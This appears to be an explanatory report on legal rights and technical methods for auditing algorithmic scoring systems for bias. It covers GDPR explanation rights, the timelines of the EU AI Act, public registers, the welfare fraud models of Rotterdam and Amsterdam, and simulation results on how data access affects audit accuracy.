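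On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that the company could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

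If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The right applies to automated decisions, so a scoring company might reply that its client made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's article *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU had already limited this defence in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA. A score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. SafeRent's argument that landlords made the final decision would therefore be weaker in the EU if the landlords mostly followed its scores. But an agency whose staff often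 overrule a score could still argue that the right does not apply.

### What one explanation can show

An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is similar to a paired test that the company runs for the customer. Suppose a credit firm tells a woman that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for more than a year. She can check the firm's record of when she moved and argue that a recent move is a poor reason to refuse her a phone contract. But the firm chose which fact to change. If she asks what would have happened if she had been a citizen, the firm may truthfully answer that its model does not use nationality.

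Now suppose the firm refuses everyone who has moved in the past year and nobody else. If 30% of immigrant applicants and 10% of other applicants have moved, the firm refuses immigrants three times as often. Every refused applicant gets the same accurate letter, which does not mention the gap. Detecting the gap reliably requires results from about 59 people in each group.

Pooling the letters would not be enough, because people the firm accepted have little reason to ask for an explanation. If a campaign collected 100 refusal letters and 60 came from immigrants, it would need to know how many immigrants had applied to tell whether that share was high. The Uber drivers who pooled their records avoided part of this problem, because any driver could request his records, whether or not his pay had fallen.

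### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which also contains the partial ban on predictive policing, creates further duties for systems that it classes as "high-risk". The main list of these, Annex III, covers uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Three articles matter most for outsiders:

| Article | Duty | What an outsider gains | When it takes practical effect |
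|---|---|---|---|
| 26(11) | Tell people that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them | Awareness | 2 December 2027 |
| 49 | Register the system, and any use of it by a public body, in an EU database | Awareness | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explain, on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Part of the output | 2 December 2027 |

The duty to notify people is broader than the GDPR's right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies the duty even to systems that only assist in a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Police systems instead fall under a separate directive on police data, which lets countries delay or withhold information that could obstruct an investigation.

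Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Notifying representatives may help auditing more than notifying one person would, because a union can ask all its members for their results and compare them.

Article 86 could help people when a human decides their case with advice from a model. Under the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that this may limit the article's practical effect, since it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

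These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

The EU did not postpone the sections containing Article 49, on registration, and Article 86, on the right to an explanation, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives August 2026 as the starting date for that right. But in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed changes, officials explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, neither the right to an explanation nor the registration requirement has any practical effect.

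Systems in service before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that kept its credit model unchanged could therefore avoid the new duties indefinitely, and a city that scores benefit claimants today could wait until 2030 to tell them. Until the duties apply, people who want an explanation have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

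California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. Businesses have until January 2027 to start notifying people in advance and explaining decisions on request. The rules do not bind public agencies, so they would not help a family scored by a public child-welfare agency.

### Public registers

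A register can inform people who have never received a decision, including journalists and campaigners who want to know where to look. The EU's database will cover only some of the systems that interest them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies selling Annex III systems must register them and public bodies must register their use of them, but private users need not. A resident could therefore find out that her city scores benefit claimants, but not that her bank uses a particular credit model, even if the model itself is registered.

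Police, migration and border systems go into a section of the register that the public cannot see. The European Commission's *Article 49* limits access to the Commission and certain national authorities. Residents could not have found PredPol's software in the register even if these rules had applied to it.

The Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register a system if they conclude that it is on the Annex III list but poses too little risk to count as high-risk. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and settled on a simplified procedure. But companies no longer have to include a summary of their grounds for claiming the exemption. The public will see that a company has judged its own product not to be high-risk, but only the authorities can ask for the full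 assessment.

A register also leaves out any tool that an organisation does not report. The British government announced in 2024 that central departments would have to describe their algorithmic tools in public records. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had held just 33 records in January. Nobody has a full list of the tools in use, so the missing share is unknown, but 33 seems far too few for the whole of central government.

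Even a correct entry may go unread. New York City listed its child-welfare model every year, but many parents' lawyers did not read the listing. A notice in each family's case file would have reached them much sooner.

### Running Rotterdam's fraud model

Notices, explanations and registers do not let anyone choose a system's inputs. Journalists gained that ability for a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to score about 30,000 people on welfare. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' opinions of the recipients.

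WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data after negotiations under freedom of information law. With a working copy, they could privately run thousands of paired tests on invented welfare recipients. In March 2023, they reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

A paired test on one invented person shows only how the model treats that person. Rotterdam's model combined hundreds of decision trees, each of which checks a series of facts about a person, with each result determining the next check. The effect of being a woman can therefore depend on her age, her family and the rest of her record. Testers need many different profiles that resemble those of real recipients. Otherwise they may find a large effect in a combination of facts that rarely occurs.

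The training data helped with this and also let the reporters look for the source of the problem. The model had learned from earlier investigations, so it could repeat any bias in whom the city had chosen to investigate. But the reporters got access too late to protect the people the model had scored. The city had stopped using the model in 2021, after its own court of audit warned that the results could be biased.

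In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net investigated the family allowance fund's fraud model with much less access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) recounts that the group knew the model's objective but had neither a dataset of real cases nor a way to query the model. The group built a replica and tested it on invented people. Any mistake in the replica becomes a mistake in the findings, and the fund can say that its own model behaves differently.

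### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to open its model to criticism before relying on it. The city designed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The model used only 15 characteristics and left out sex and nationality. Officials consulted outside experts and presented the plan to the city's Participation Council, whose members include welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the plan. The city also gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw access to the project, and they published an account in 2025.

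Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reduced the gap by changing the weight of different cases in the training data. In the city's 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city abandoned it.

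This was a better outcome than Rotterdam's for the people who would have been scored. But publishing the design in advance would not have been enough to find the later bias, which appeared only when the city ran the model on new applicants. The city found it in the pilot because it compared the results by group, and it was willing to stop. The Participation Council's main objections were about whether the city should treat welfare applicants as suspects at all, and equal error rates would not have resolved them.

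### How much data an auditor needs

Most organisations will not release a working model. Zaccour and colleagues tested how much an outsider can learn with more limited access by simulating audits whose correct answers they already knew.

The researchers used two public datasets from the United States. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and a model predicted which of them would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and a second model predicted which of them had public health insurance. In each case, the simulated organisation trained its model on 70% of the records, and the auditor used the other 30% to measure the difference between racial groups. The researchers repeated this with 100 random splits of the data.

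They gave the auditor three levels of access:

- Summary counts of the model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group.
- Records of individuals, together with the model's predictions or a way to obtain them.
- Records of individuals without predictions, but with enough information about the type of model to build a replica.

### Summary counts

The counts form what statisticians call a confusion matrix. Suppose a welfare agency publishes these figures on 1,000 immigrants and 1,000 other people:

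| Group | Flagged, fraud | Flagged, no fraud | Not flagged, fraud | Not flagged, no fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 60 | 240 | 40 | 660 |
| Others | 60 | 90 | 40 | 810 |

Both groups contain 100 people who committed fraud and 900 who did not. The model flagged 240 of the 900 innocent immigrants (27%) and 90 of the 900 innocent people in the other group (10%). Anyone could calculate these rates from eight counts, without knowing the model's formula or seeing individual files. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts to examine the tax authority's childcare-benefit fraud model, and the analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

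Small counts can still expose people, because if only one person in a group was flagged, the table might reveal who it was. An organisation can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record noticeably changes the published result. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues tested, the average size of the noise in each count is 1/ε, where the organisation chooses ε. A count changes by two people on average at ε = 0.5 and by 20 at ε = 0.05. The lower setting protects people better but could badly distort the figures for a small group.

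The noise had little effect on the results in the simulations. With 1,000 people, an ε of about 0.5 gave reliable results, and with more than 5,000, 0.05 was enough. The researchers conclude that organisations should publish such counts by default, so that nobody has to file a public records request for them.

A real agency may be unable to fill in the table, however. The simulations assume that the auditor knows every person's true outcome and group, but an agency that investigates only the people it flags does not know how many of the others committed fraud. It could obtain the missing outcomes by investigating a random sample of people regardless of their score, but this would subject some of them to an investigation they would otherwise have avoided. Goldman Sachs would have lacked the group data, because it did not ask Apple Card applicants their sex.

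### Records with parts removed

Summary counts cannot show why a model treats groups differently. For that, an auditor needs individual records, and organisations often remove some of the information to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues damaged the records in several ways and checked how often the auditor's estimate still fell within the 95% confidence interval from the complete audit. They did this for the original models and for versions with a very large racial disparity. With access to the model's predictions, the shares were:

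| Change to the records | Parole, original | Parole, large disparity | Insurance, original | Insurance, large disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only 30% of people | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Remove one characteristic | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Delete 5% of key values for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Replace real people with synthetic ones (CTGAN method) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |

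These figures make some of the changes look worse than they are. An estimate can fall outside a narrow interval and still lead to the right conclusion. For example, deleting some values from the disadvantaged group's records made a large disparity look slightly smaller, but an auditor would still have noticed the disparity.

Small samples caused more serious mistakes. When the parole model's true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to bias against the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500. Ordinary sampling error would cause this reversal in only about 1% and 5% of samples, so the higher figures probably also include variation from how the study resampled and divided the data. An auditor with a single sample of 1,000 may be less likely to make this mistake than the paper suggests, but 500 people is still a small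 sample for a gap of this size.

Synthetic data was the worst option. A program generates records of invented people with statistical properties similar to those of the real records, so that nobody has to share a real file. One widely used program, PrivBayes, produced data that made treatment look equal whether the true disparity was small or large. A company could release such data in good faith and appear to have proved its model was fair.

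The researchers created the versions with a large disparity artificially, by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. In practice, a model usually disadvantages a group because its members differ in income, address or other characteristics that the model uses. The links between group membership and those characteristics might survive the removal of a characteristic, or the switch to synthetic data, better or worse than the artificial links did. But PrivBayes also hid the smaller disparities in the original models, so the warning about it does not depend on the artificial cases.

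With enough records, building a replica worked about as well as having the real predictions. For the parole model, the auditor needed about 160% more records, because some were needed to train the replica. The simulated auditor also knew the model's type and settings, which outsiders rarely know.

The plain-language summary *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) recommends taking evidence of bias seriously even if the data is imperfect, because incomplete data tends to hide disparities. This is generally right for a model with a large disparity. But in the researchers' own results, the auditor overestimated the difference when a model treated groups almost equally and the disadvantaged group had more missing values. A company accused of bias based on incomplete records could therefore reasonably ask whose data was missing.

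### Privacy, trade secrets and cheating

Organisations give three main reasons for refusing access: it would expose personal data, reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. The strength of each reason depends on what they would have to release. The eight counts in the fraud example would be little help to a competitor or a fraudster because they reveal none of the characteristics the model uses, whereas a full copy of the model could help both.

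Removing names from records may not protect the people in them, because an unusual combination of age, address and family can identify someone. Zaccour and colleagues recommend that auditors analyse complete records inside a secure system, without taking copies away. They note that financial auditors routinely handle confidential information under similar safeguards. This arrangement would suit researchers and journalists better than ordinary users, who would probably have to persuade a researcher or journalist to investigate.

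The CJEU's approach to trade secrets in individual explanations could also work for audits. A company would show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which would decide how much an auditor needed to see. At present, many organisations can refuse access. The Dutch government did not allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare-fraud system. Britain abandoned a biased visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it.

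The EU's July 2026 amendments make some bias testing easier for the organisations themselves by letting them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. To help show that this last condition is met, an organisation could cite Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, in which synthetic data failed. But the amendments do not oblige anyone to look for bias, and an organisation that relies on this permission may not let other parties see the sensitive data. It could check its own model for racial bias, but it would need another legal basis to let an outside auditor repeat the test with the same records.
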